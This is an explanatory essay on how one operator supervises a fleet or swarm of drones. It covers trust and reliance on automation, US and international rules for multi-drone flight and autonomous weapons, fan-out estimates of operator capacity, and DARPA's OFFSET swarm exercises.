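# One operator, many drones: trust, transparency and the division of control

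## The operator, the fleet and the three design questions

In multi-drone supervision, one person directs several unmanned aircraft that steer themselves. For example, a rescue worker searching for a missing walker might follow six drones on a map of a valley. She has drawn the boundary of the search area, and the software has divided it into strips, assigned one to each drone and planned routes that keep the aircraft apart. Four drones are flying their strips without incident. The fifth has sent back a picture of a warm shape under some trees. The sixth is using its battery faster than planned, and the software proposes to bring it home and give the rest of its strip to a neighbouring drone. The rescue worker has to examine the picture, judge the proposal and keep some track of the other four drones, which may be quiet because all is well or because a camera has failed.

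Flying a single drone by hand is a different job. The pilot moves the sticks, sees the aircraft respond and corrects repeatedly, and often notices a fault because the aircraft stops responding as it should. The rescue worker does not get this direct feedback from any of her six drones. She knows about each one only what she has had time to read on the display. Most of her skill lies in choosing where to look next and recognising when to overrule a plan she did not make.

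Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call her job *supervisory control*. She sets goals for the automation, monitors it and intervenes when needed, instead of steering continuously. The automation may carry on by itself while she checks and adjusts it from time to time, or it may carry out one instruction, report back and wait for the next. Either way, the automation on board makes the fast corrections that keep the aircraft level, so a two-second delay on the radio link, which could make a hand-flown drone uncontrollable, does not disturb the flight. The operator does need longer to assign a task and to find out whether the drone has completed it.

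### Fleets and swarms

A *fleet* here means all the drones that one operator is responsible for at one time, whether or not they coordinate with each other. A *swarm* is a fleet whose drones coordinate among themselves, so the operator commands groups rather than single drones. The distinction does not depend on the number of drones. Five drones inspecting five bridges independently are a fleet but not a swarm. The six drones over the valley are a small swarm because the software divides the strips among them and reassigns the strips.

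When drones are tasked separately, each one added gives the operator another task to set and another flight to follow. With a swarm, she can ask for a survey of a building and let the software decide which drone photographs which wall, so adding a drone may not require another command. But because she commands the group, she no longer knows offhand what each drone is doing, and if one wall is missing from the survey, she has to work out why.

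Most drones today have neither arrangement. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) reports that each US military drone needs at least one trained operator for all but the most basic tasks. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026) points out that this does not scale, because commanders cannot spare a soldier for every drone. The US Navy has tested groups of vehicles for more than a decade, but by Defense One's account one series of tests used about a dozen autonomous boats in very simple manoeuvres and another used choreographed manoeuvres. Choreographed manoeuvres are coordinated by a script written beforehand, which leaves an operator little to supervise.

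In a test on 8 January 2026, one leader drone and three expendable attack drones struck three simulated tanks within seconds of each other. According to Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, a single person designated the targets and left the details to the software.

Civil operators face the same problem of numbers. *Computing on the Fly* (Butler, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop of 47 experts on non-military drones, cites a forecast by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) of 2.6 million commercial drones by 2035, three times today's number. In one of the report's scenarios for that year, operators monitor thousands of flights an hour along fixed routes, ready to intervene when a drone approaches the limits within which its designers have verified it to be safe. Researchers call the number of drones one person can handle at once *fan-out*. The forecasts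 do not give this number, and it has to be measured.

### Workload and situation awareness

The operator's attention is the scarce resource, and *workload* is the demand a task places on it. Lin and colleagues (2023), who study control rooms in nuclear plants, define workload broadly as the allocation of mental processing resources to meet task demands, and concede that it is hard to measure. In the valley, workload jumps when the warm shape and the battery proposal arrive together, although the number of drones has not changed.

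*What to Automate* (2013) describes automation as a common way to reduce the workload of people operating complex systems, including unmanned vehicles, when concurrent tasks threaten to push them to or past their mental limits. But the *Automation* chapter of the FAA's design standard for its own systems warns that automation can also increase workload, distract people from their main task, or leave them bored and complacent. The standard permits designers to automate a function only if doing so improves the system's performance without reducing human involvement or situation awareness.

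*Situation awareness* means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The rescue worker perceives that the sixth drone has 30 per cent of its battery left. She understands that this will not cover both the rest of the strip and the flight home. She anticipates that in ten minutes no drone will be searching the northern slope. A display that shows six accurate battery levels but no flight times may help her with the first step but not the others. Low workload does not guarantee awareness either, since an operator who has had nothing to do for half an hour may have very little idea where her drones are.

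### Trust, reliance and the four outcomes

Since nobody can check everything that six drones do, the operator has to take some of it on trust. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that connected research on trust between people with research on machines, gives the standard definition of *trust* as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person achieve a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. An operator who sends a drone into a gorge where she will lose radio contact needs trust, because she cannot know what the drone will do there and the search depends on it. If she could watch every second of the flight and take over without harming the search, she would hardly need trust.

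*Reliance* is whether the operator accepts, checks or overrides the automation's work. Unlike trust, which is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour that researchers can observe directly. According to *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, they typically count how often an operator leaves automatic control alone over a given period when no alert has sounded. In a fleet, though, researchers can't tell from this count whether she left a drone alone because she was confident in it or because she had forgotten about it.

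*Calibration* is the match between an operator's trust and what the automation can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. Suppose a detector recognises people correctly 95 per cent of the time over open ground and 60 per cent of the time over forest, and the operator assumes it is right about 80 per cent of the time everywhere. Her overall estimate may be close, but she will check too much over open ground and too little over forest. Lee and See therefore also want trust to have good *resolution*, so that large differences in capability produce large differences in trust, and to be *specific* to the particular function and the current conditions.

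Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley (1997) named the two ways of getting reliance wrong. *Misuse* is overreliance, or relying on automation when it is wrong, and *disuse* is rejecting or ignoring automation when it is right. Lee and See give an example of each from outside aviation. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so missed out on their potential benefits.

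There are two ways of getting it right and two of getting it wrong, which makes four outcomes. Here the detector advises the rescue worker on whether a picture shows a person.

| | The advice is correct | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The operator accepts it** | *Hit*: she sends help to a shape marked as a person, and it is the walker | *Misuse*: she passes over a picture marked as empty, and the walker is in it |
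| **The operator rejects or ignores it** | *Disuse*: she dismisses an alert as another warm rock, and it is the walker | *Correct rejection*: she dismisses an alert, and it is a warm rock |

An operator who accepts everything will score every possible hit but no correct rejections. If the detector is good, her overall record will look excellent even though she has contributed nothing.

Designers could often have foreseen the cause of disuse. Parasuraman and Riley trace much of it to false alarms, which multiply when designers set an alert's threshold without considering how rare the target is. Suppose the drones take 10,000 pictures and the walker appears in ten of them. A detector that marks nine of those ten, and wrongly marks one per cent of the empty pictures, will produce about 109 alerts, of which nine are right. An operator who stops looking closely after a hundred false alarms from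 warm rocks is reacting reasonably. Parasuraman and Riley call the designer's part in such failures *abuse*, by which they mean automating functions without due regard for the people who must work with the result, so that the operator is left to do whatever the automation doesn't.

### Why an operator may rely on advice that she does not trust

Trust and reliance don't always move together, so a questionnaire about trust will not reliably predict reliance. Lee and See explain why with a chain borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs about the automation shape an attitude (trust), the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Workload, self-confidence and lack of time all affect the later links. An operator may trust the route planner and still steer a drone herself, because setting up the planner would take longer than the detour.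 Or she may doubt the planner and accept its route anyway, because three other drones need her attention and she has no time to work out a better route.

The review *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (2016) reports that people under high workload often consciously decide to rely on automation they know is imperfect. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) describes how a task that seems harder can lead people to follow automated advice even where they would have judged better alone. It also notes that hard tasks cause the automation to make more errors, and that people who notice these errors may rely on it less.

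Trust may also change as workload rises. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (2023) cites evidence that trust increases with the difficulty of the task. If so, some overloaded operators do come to trust the advice they accept, and an observer who sees only the acceptance cannot tell them from operators who accept it reluctantly. The same paper notes that people's trust in automation may not predict whether they detect its failures. In an older experiment that Lee and See recount, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4 per cent of its failures, while people who scored low caught only 18.7 per cent. One experiment is limited evidence, but it should discourage screening out trusting operators in the hope of reducing misuse.

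### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator

The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator is probably the most ambitious current attempt to put one person in charge of many machines. The US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, launched it on 13 January 2026 as a competition with up to $100 million in prizes. The aim is software that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions for vehicles of any make, according to *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), a notice from the Defense Innovation Unit, the department's office for commercial technology. Companies compete in a series of short, increasingly difficult stages, and a company that fails one drops out.

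Breaking Defense reported sample orders from the guidance for competitors. One, "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", leaves little room for interpretation. Another tells the vehicles to hold position and save their batteries unless a threat crosses a certain line, so the software would have to decide what counts as a threat. Plain language is easy to speak, but the speaker can hand over a decision without noticing. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's models would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions for two of the competing companies, and would have no part in operating the swarm or in targeting. For an order like the second one, it may be hard to keep translating separate from deciding.

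Two of the programme's stated requirements concern the operator's understanding. In the launch notice, Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the military group behind the challenge, insists that the human must always clearly understand what the system is doing and why. The guidance also requires the display to show accurately whether the vehicles are in contact, "preventing false assumptions of control". This is sensible, since enemy jamming may cut the link while the vehicles carry on with their last order.

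On 19 November 2026 the department announced that it had advanced the programme. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) relays the department's claim that the software lets a single operator direct a mixed fleet. It also quotes a Navy SEAL with a senior post in the department's work on unmanned systems, who says that the programme is building capabilities that "cut operator workload". The article does not report the number of vehicles per operator, workload scores with and without the software, or how often the software misread an order and how often the operator caught the mistake. The programme is therefore good evidence of what the department wants one operator to do, but it does not yet show how well an operator can do it. The department says that it will publish the results when the challenge is complete.

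### What to trust, what to see, what to decide

Anyone who designs or judges such a system faces three questions: what the operator should trust the automation to do, what the operator must see, and what the operator must decide. Each answer changes the other two, so it is hard to split the questions among a psychologist, an interface designer and a lawyer.

Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that support an operator's trust: how well the automation performs, how it works, and why its designers built it. A display that reports only the detector's success rate covers only performance. The operator also needs to know that the detector relies on temperature contrast, so that she can expect it to do badly over sun-warmed rock before it has failed there. Lee and See note that trust based on only one of these kinds of information tends to be fragile.

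The information the operator must see depends on the decisions she must make. If she has to approve the transfer of a strip from one drone to another, she needs the battery levels, the flying times and some indication of what the second drone will leave undone. If the software transfers the strip by itself, a short notice may be enough.

What the operator can decide depends on how much else she can leave to the drones. If twelve drones each ask for approval every two minutes, a request arrives every ten seconds on average. If a proper check takes fifteen seconds, she falls behind at once and will soon approve requests she has not read. She still has full formal authority, but she decides almost nothing. The law may reserve certain decisions for her regardless, in which case the designer has to free up time for them by automating something else.

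Taking decisions away from the operator also has drawbacks. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (2022) compared several levels of automation in teams of people and drones. The two higher levels lowered participants' stress and workload and improved overall performance. But when participants had a veto over the drones' choices, they showed signs of complacency, both in their decisions and in detecting the drones' mistakes. Trust scores did not differ significantly between the levels, so a designer who only asked participants how much they trusted the drones could easily have missed the problem.

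## What the rules require of the person in charge

The law assigns certain duties to a person before designers decide what to leave to the drones. In the United States, those duties depend on which part of the aviation regulations covers the flight. The FAA wrote Part 107, in force since 2016, for one pilot watching one small drone. Its proposed Part 108 would cover routine flights beyond anyone's sight by aircraft that mostly fly themselves. Armed drones come under separate rules.

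### One pilot, one drone and the waiver

eCFR's *Part 107* (2016), the government's online text of the regulation, prohibits anyone from flying, commanding or acting as visual observer for more than one unmanned aircraft at the same time (section 107.35). The *remote pilot in command* is directly responsible for the flight and has final authority over it. She must be able to direct the aircraft to follow the rules, and must make sure that it will pose no undue hazard if she loses control of it.

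Part 107 also requires her to be able to see the aircraft with her own eyes throughout the flight. Either she or an observer must keep watch to know the aircraft's position, altitude, tilt and heading, and to spot other air traffic and any danger to people. Even a good map display does not satisfy this rule.

The rescue worker flying six drones over a valley would break the limit on how many drones one person may fly, and would break the line-of-sight rule as soon as a drone went behind a ridge. To fly under Part 107, her service would need the FAA to waive both rules. Public-safety agencies can also fly under Part 91, the general flight rules, with an FAA authorisation, according to DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025). A waiver applicant has to show that the operation can be done safely under the waiver's conditions. Rupprecht Law's *Sample 107.35 Waiver Application*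 reproduces the FAA's model application for four identical eight-rotor drones, with a warning that it addresses the hazards of only one scenario. Drone light shows also fly under waivers, including the Orlando show that ended in an accident.

A waiver of section 107.35 lets a pilot fly more than one drone at a time but doesn't change the pilot's responsibilities. The FAA cannot waive the rule on final authority under Part 107. Our rescue worker would be as responsible for the sixth drone as for the first, and would still have to be able to direct it.

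These approvals can cover many drones per operator. Percepto, which makes drones that fly inspections from docking stations at industrial sites, announced in 2025 that the FAA had allowed one operator to supervise up to 30 of them. The big delivery companies mostly need exemptions from rules written for crewed aircraft instead, because Part 107 does not apply to air carriers. FAA safety experts have historically assessed each aircraft and operation individually, according to the agency's *Drone Integration BVLOS Concept of Operations* (2025). (BVLOS means beyond visual line of sight.) A ratio from one such approval is therefore weak evidence for another operation. Supervising 30 drones that repeat known routes over fenced sites is much less demanding than supervising six that are searching a forest.

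### Proposed Part 108

The FAA published its proposal for Part 108 on 7 August 2025. It would allow routine flights beyond visual line of sight, mostly below 400 feet, by aircraft weighing up to 1,320 pounds. Lower-risk operations would need a permit, and larger or riskier ones would need a certificate, which brings closer oversight. The FAA's concept document describes the idea as a shift of responsibility "from humans to systems and from individuals to organizations". Individuals would remain accountable for their own actions, but the FAA would hold the organisation liable for an unsafe outcome.

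Every organisation would need an *operations supervisor*, though recreational flyers would not. In a passage that DroneXL quotes, the FAA makes this person directly responsible for the safety and security of every flight and gives them final authority over how the aircraft are operated. Part 107 describes the pilot in nearly the same terms, but the supervisor need not watch any of the flights and may be closer to a head of operations than to a pilot.

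The person who monitors the aircraft is the *flight coordinator*. According to DroneXL, an organisation would need one only if the manufacturer's operating instructions call for one. If a manufacturer decided its aircraft needed no coordinator and the FAA agreed, the aircraft could fly with nobody monitoring it. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* omits this exception and lists both positions as required for certificated organisations, but the concept document includes it, providing for coordinators "if necessitated by the aircraft design". Neither position would require a pilot's certificate.

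The proposal sets no fixed number of drones per coordinator. According to Nilsson (2025), in *The BVLOS Rulemaking*, proposed section 108.210(b) would forbid an organisation to give a coordinator more aircraft than that person can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions, as assessed by FAA-approved standards. The manufacturer would also have to permit more than one aircraft per coordinator, according to DroneXL, and the FAA says in its fact sheet that it would evaluate proposals to fly several drones case by case. Permits would separately limit how many aircraft an organisation may have, but a company with 20 aircraft could still assign them all to one coordinator or share them among ten.

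The rules' wording on emergencies is likely to matter most. Suppose a coordinator can comfortably watch 20 drones in calm weather and needs one minute to divert a drone to a safe landing place. If a storm forces eight to divert at once, the last one waits seven minutes before she gets to it. Whether 20 is a safe number then depends on what that drone does while it waits, which its design determines far more than her skill does.

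### What intervention the proposal expects

According to the fact sheet, coordinators would "intervene to ensure safe conditions, if necessary". The proposal would rule out sticks, pedals, throttles and the joystick controllers that hobbyists use. It would allow buttons, knobs and touchscreens only for simple commands, such as a change of speed, altitude or heading. If one of the drones over the valley drifted towards a cliff, the rescue worker could order it to climb or turn, but she could not fly it manually.

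Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* compares the coordinator to a traditional pilot in command. I think the comparison is only half right, because the coordinator watches the flight as a pilot would but lacks a pilot's controls, and the supervisor has final authority.

Industry groups and many drone companies objected to the ban on manual control. According to DLA Piper (2025), they argued that it would remove human intervention as a safety backstop and ground existing operations that rely on skilled pilots. The objection is strongest for a company whose pilots now fly one drone each. A person in charge of six drones can fly only one by hand, leaving the other five unwatched.

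A harder problem is whether a person with so little to do will notice when to intervene. Amy Pritchett, who heads aerospace engineering at Penn State University, told an aviation conference in 2026 that current designs make people responsible but give them a job they do badly, monitoring for rare failures. Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* (2026) reports her remarks. She was criticizing aviation in general, but her criticism fits the flight coordinator well.

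The proposal would require a coordinator to have five hours' experience on the particular make and model in the past 12 months. Transport unions consider this far too little. Their federation, TTD, pointed out in *FAA Must Prioritize Safety* (2025) that other commercial operations require at least 25 hours of revenue flying with a check pilot. It also objected that the five hours could all be training flights, and asked for pilot certification equivalent to that of crewed aviation. It did not ask for a limit on the number of drones per person.

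None of this is law yet. The FAA sent the final rule to OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations, on 10 July 2026. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) noted that the rule's substance was not public. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that it was still under review on 3 December, four days before Congress's deadline. The FAA has made significant changes between proposal and final rule before, so a designer should not treat the details above as settled. One detail to watch is the plan to stop issuing new Part 107 waivers for flights beyond visual line of sight, because the rescue service might use such a waiver today.

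### The JARUS automation levels

Part 108 would address whether an aircraft needs a coordinator at all. The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of aviation regulators from many countries, instead starts by grading the automation of each function separately in its *Methodology for Evaluation of Automation for UAS Operations* (2023). The same drone can therefore be rated highly automated at avoiding terrain and barely automated at recognising people. JARUS's recommendations are not binding until a regulator adopts them.

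| Level | What the machine does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Manual operation | Nothing | Carries out the function |
| 1. Assisted operation | Supports the human, for example with information | Carries out the function |
| 2. Task reduction | Takes over part of the work | Carries out the function with less effort |
| 3. Supervised automation | Carries out the function | Monitors it and intervenes as required |
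| 4. Manage by exception | Carries out the function and alerts the human to a problem | Need not monitor, but can intervene after an alert |
| 5. Full automation | Carries out the function | Cannot intervene in real time |

For a fleet, the big step is from level 3 to level 4. At level 3 every additional drone is one more thing to monitor. At level 4 the operator can wait for an alert, which makes a larger fleet possible but also means that nobody may notice a fault that the drone fails to detect. (Human-factors researchers use "management by exception" more narrowly, for automation that acts unless the operator vetoes it in time.)

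JARUS has also treated the management of several simultaneous flights as a separate topic, which NEDO (2025), a Japanese government research agency, covers in its survey of one-to-many operations abroad. In Europe, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) relies on a JARUS risk assessment for operations beyond its simplest category. One of the assessment's safety objectives requires a human-factors evaluation to have found the interface appropriate for the mission. An inspection or analysis may be enough for low-risk operations, while riskier ones call for demonstrations or simulations. The applicant must therefore provide some evidence about the display, although the objective does not prescribe what the display must contain.

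### Human judgment over weapons

The main text for US weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of War reissued on 25 January 2023. It requires designers to allow commanders and operators to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department can revise the directive at any time, so designers should check for a later edition.

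The 2023 text does not require a person to approve every strike. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It permits such systems subject to review, and senior officials must normally approve them before formal development and again before fielding. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. In the January 2026 test, one person designated three simulated tanks and software coordinated the drones' attack, so the system appears to have been semi-autonomous.

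Two further requirements bear directly on fleets. If a semi-autonomous weapon loses its radio link, it must not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, show them the system's status and give them clear procedures for switching functions on and off. An interface could meet these interface requirements for one drone but still overwhelm the operator when the operator controls twenty.

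The US government has explained in UN discussions that the term "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because no single level of human judgment suits every weapon and situation. This is reasonable for a directive that covers both missile defences and small drones. But it also means that an operator with ten seconds to consider a target and one with ten minutes could both be exercising an appropriate level of judgment, depending on who decides. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 is similarly general. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, summarise it as requiring AI that the government fields for national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable under rigorous testing.

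International rules are at an earlier stage. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to draft a text, and the governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. For now, the decision places no new requirements on designers.

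### Outcomes or fixed ratios

Part 107 lists what the person in charge must be able to perceive, but only for a single drone. When one person is in charge of several, the rules use broader terms such as "safely managed" and "appropriate". They are fairly clear about who will answer for an accident, but much less clear about what that person must have been able to see or do to prevent it.

Regulators could close the gap by setting a numerical limit, such as ten drones per person. An inspector can check compliance in a minute, before anything has gone wrong. A limit also protects an operator whose employer gives her more drones to avoid hiring someone else, because she can refuse them without having to prove that they would overload her. The FAA already accepts this reasoning for fatigue. According to DroneXL, the proposed Part 108 would limit staff to a 14-hour duty day and a 50-hour week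 rather than let each company decide how long its staff can safely work.

The argument against a fixed ratio is that drones vary far more than people's need for sleep does. One operator may easily supervise ten deliveries along separate routes but be unable to manage three drones in smoke near a helicopter. NASA's working group on the subject has discussed the effects "(or lack thereof)" of the number of aircraft on workload and situation awareness, so more drones may not even mean more work. A fixed ratio would also become outdated quickly because, as the FAA observes in its concept document, a manufacturer may produce a model for only a few months before changing it. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* argues more generally that regulators should set performance standards and let companies choose how to meet them, though it also calls for enough inspectors and enforcement powers to ensure that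 they do.

An outcome rule suits such varied operations better, but only if somebody measures the outcome. "No more than can be safely managed" means almost nothing if the company decides for itself what is safe and learns from a crash that it was wrong. The FAA-approved standards that Nilsson mentions could prevent this by requiring a test and writing the approved number into each organisation's permission. Each company would then have a fixed ratio based on tests of its own aircraft, display and staff, and would have to repeat the test to raise it. The test should include several drones needing help at once, because an operator who copes easily when little is happening may not be able to manage the fleet in an emergency.

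## Estimating how many drones one person can supervise

Most estimates of how many drones one person can supervise start from fan-out, a measure that Olsen and Goodrich developed for autonomous robots in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. It requires only two measurements, and researchers still use it, for example in *FleetScape* (2026), which describes a mixed-reality display for drone fleets.

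### The fan-out formula

*Neglect time* (NT) is how long a drone performs acceptably while nobody attends to it. *Interaction time* (IT) is how long the operator then needs to bring it back to acceptable performance. This time covers working out what is wrong, deciding what to do and sending the command.

Suppose a search drone can fly for 120 seconds before it needs something, and the rescue worker takes 20 seconds to deal with it. Once she has dealt with the first drone, she has 120 seconds before it needs her again. In that time she can deal with 120/20 = 6 others. Adding the first drone back in gives seven:

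FO = NT/IT + 1 = 120/20 + 1 = 7

Each drone's full cycle lasts 140 seconds, and attending to seven drones for 20 seconds each takes up all of the operator's time. The formula also assumes that the drones are identical and independent, and that their requests arrive one after another. If two arrive together, one drone has to wait, and she has no spare time to catch up.

A drone's neglect time depends on what counts as acceptable performance. A drone that hovers when it is unsure of its route has a long neglect time if hovering is harmless, but a short one if it is searching for someone who is freezing on a hillside. The same drone can therefore have a different fan-out on each mission.

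In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested the idea with people who assigned goals to simulated robots in a search task. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that the benefit of extra robots in their study levelled off at about eight, and that Olsen and Wood suspected this number depended heavily on the task. The 2014 experiments supported their suspicion, since some of the tasks showed no levelling off.

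### Waiting for attention

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that a drone spends waiting for its operator. They distinguish three kinds of wait:

- *Interaction wait* is the time a drone waits while the operator is working on its problem. It includes the time she needs to reorient herself after switching from another drone, and the formula already counts it as part of IT.
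- *Queue wait* builds up when several drones need her at once and she can deal with only one.
- *Situation-awareness wait* builds up when a drone needs her and she has not noticed.

The last two make up the waiting time, WT, in a revised formula. If each 20-second interaction comes after 20 seconds of waiting, the seven drones in the example become four:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1 = 120/(20 + 20) + 1 = 4

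With four drones, each cycle lasts 160 seconds and the operator works for only 80 of them. The revised formula counts waiting as if it used up her time. This overstates the effect of queues, because while one drone waits, she is busy with another whose interaction time is already in the sum. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as a more conservative upper limit, not as a prediction of the exact number. Waiting times also grow with the fleet, so a company cannot use waiting times measured with four drones to justify giving one operator twelve.

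To see how long real waits are, Cummings and Mitchell had twelve people each supervise four armed drones in a simulated attack on air defences. Most were student or serving officers, and none had flown drones operationally. Each took part in two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that called for a change of plan and one with thirteen. Four groups of three received different amounts of help. The first had a table of times, the second had the same information as a coloured timeline, and the third had a timeline that also highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended ways to avoid them. For the last group, the software armed and fired the weapons unless the participant vetoed it within 30 seconds, an arrangement called management by exception.

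Interaction waits averaged 81.5 seconds, queue waits 35.0 seconds, and waits for problems the participant had not noticed 263.7 seconds. The simulation ran several times faster than real time, so the proportions matter more than the seconds. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 per cent of all waiting in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. In a typical case, a participant forgot to order a drone to fire and left it circling over its target.

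Including the waits cut the estimated capacity in the harder session by between 36 and 67 per cent, depending on the display. Cuts of that size would reduce the textbook answer of seven drones to four or two. The smallest cut, 36 per cent, was for management by exception, and it arose entirely because people failed to notice things. The group with recommendations became absorbed in smoothing out future busy periods and lost track of the drones that needed attention at the time. By the revised estimate, they were not effectively controlling even the four drones they had.

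With three people per display, another sample could easily rank the displays differently. The finding that unnoticed problems dominated is better supported, because it held in both sessions and did not differ significantly between displays. It also means that a faster interface will help less than expected if it only shortens interactions.

### How busy an operator can be

The basic formula assumes the operator is busy all the time, but Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy for more than 70 per cent of the time. In the first example, 70 per cent of the 140-second cycle is 98 seconds, enough for four drones at 20 seconds each. This matches the answer with waiting only by coincidence. The limit is a useful check, but it doesn't distinguish an operator who has nothing to do from one who has missed something. The participants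 with the longest unnoticed waits were, by definition, inactive during those waits.

Neglect time also depends on how much the operator trusts the robot. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how long a robot can operate by itself from how long its operator thinks it can. The robot's ability limits how many robots one person can supervise, and the number people achieve falls further below that limit as the gap between the two times grows. If the rescue worker's drone can manage for 120 seconds but she checks on it after 40, she can handle 40/20 + 1 = 3 drones instead of 7. If she leaves it for 180 seconds, it needs help for a minute before she returns. Trusting the drone too little or too much therefore reduces her capacity. In the paper's experiment, the two most common older models both overestimated how many robots people could handle.

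An operator with too little to do can also cause problems. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), 24 people watched between three and nine simulated driverless cars and passed any that needed help to a separate remote driver. They monitored best with five to seven cars and coped with brief surges to nine. With three cars, they tended to micromanage and hand over control unnecessarily. Drones over a forest are harder to interpret than cars on a street, so these numbers do not apply directly to drones. But the participants still monitored best with no more than seven cars, even though they did not have to fix any problems themselves.

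### The OFFSET field exercises

In contrast to these single-digit estimates, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) claim that one person can supervise 100 robots. Their paper, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, draws on OFFSET, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA that tested swarms of ground and air robots in mock towns on army bases. They studied the last of its six exercises, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, where one of the two competing teams let them measure the workload of its *swarm commanders*, the people who directed its robots.

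The robots were small rovers and quadcopters that cost about $750 to $3,900 each. They searched the town for printed markers that stood for clues, civilians, bombs and enemies. Some markers could "neutralise" a robot that came too close, and the robot then had to stop its task until a medic revived it. A typical mission began with a survey of the buildings, used the results to locate an important target and ended with its capture.

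The commander directed the robots mainly through *plays*, which the team called tactics. A play is a named group behaviour, such as surveying a building, exploring its interior or forming a cordon. The commander could choose the robots for a play individually, choose every robot with a certain label, or let a central program choose suitable robots nearby. The robots then planned their own routes, and a drone with a low battery could automatically swap places with a fresh one. The team also wrote mission plans in advance that linked many plays. At the start of a shift, the commander could send out dozens of robots with a single signal. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* quotes Adams comparing the commander to a quarterback, who selects a play and makes minor adjustments.

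The commander wore a virtual-reality headset in a room without a view of the robots. The headset showed a three-dimensional tabletop model of the town, which the commander could turn, enlarge and move with two hand controllers to inspect the sides of buildings, which a flat map hides. The display gave robots on the same play the same colour and treated them as one group. Pointing at a robot showed its battery level, radio contact, equipment and current task. A panel on the left listed the plays in progress, and one on the right listed hazards. Sounds and spoken messages announced new hazards and failed plays.

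Two commanders took turns over twelve shifts, wearing a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded speech. Software combined these readings with the noise level in the room to estimate workload every five seconds, on a scale where 60 or more counted as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 reached that level, equivalent to about half an hour of overload in 17 hours. Adams and colleagues give the share as 3.2 per cent, but these figures work out to 3.1 per cent.

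The half-hour was not spread evenly, as a selection of shifts shows.

| Shift | Robots available | Overloaded estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 13:00 | 80 virtual | 5 of 574 (0.9%) |
| 11 November, 15:00 | 26 virtual | 72 of 761 (9.5%) |
| 16 November, 10:00 | 91 real, with 30 virtual added later | 127 of 1,648 (7.7%) |
| 17 November, 12:00 | Planned 118 real; after radio failures, up to 125 virtual, then 81 real and 30 virtual | 76 of 1,250 (6.1%) |
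| 18 November, 13:30 | 140 real and 50 virtual, with two commanders | 0 of 1,046 (one commander measured) |

The same commander led both shifts on 11 November and was overloaded far more often with 26 robots than with 80. On 16 November, the other commander launched as many robots as possible while important visitors watched. Many robots got in each other's way, and the commander stepped in sooner than usual to clear the jams. During those first 35 minutes, 16 per cent of the estimates showed overload, compared with under 5 per cent after the visitors left.

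The longest unbroken overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, on 17 November. The radio network had failed repeatedly, and hardly any robots were active. Around that time the team restarted the system with 30 virtual robots, and the commander was creating plays that would not go through. Half an hour later the same commander had more than 100 virtual robots at work, and the workload estimates stayed mostly in the normal range.

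The commanders' accounts fit this. One felt "red lined" when they could not trust the software to choose robots for a play and had to pick every robot by hand. The same commander used "flying blind" to describe sending out robots when the position reports were at least half a minute old. Both said talking to colleagues outside the headset added to their workload. The prepared mission plans added little to it, although starting one was nerve-racking.

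### How well OFFSET supports the claim of 100 robots

Adams and colleagues have shown that one trained person can launch and redirect a very large group of robots outdoors, in wind and with faulty radios. No laboratory study comes close to this. It is still unclear whether one operator could run 100 drones in ordinary service, and several features of the exercise make that look easier than it would be.

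Both commanders had helped develop the system and had worked on the project for about four years. When the display failed to show a play during one shift, the commander fixed it on the spot. An ordinary operator could not have done that, and might not have known that anything was missing.

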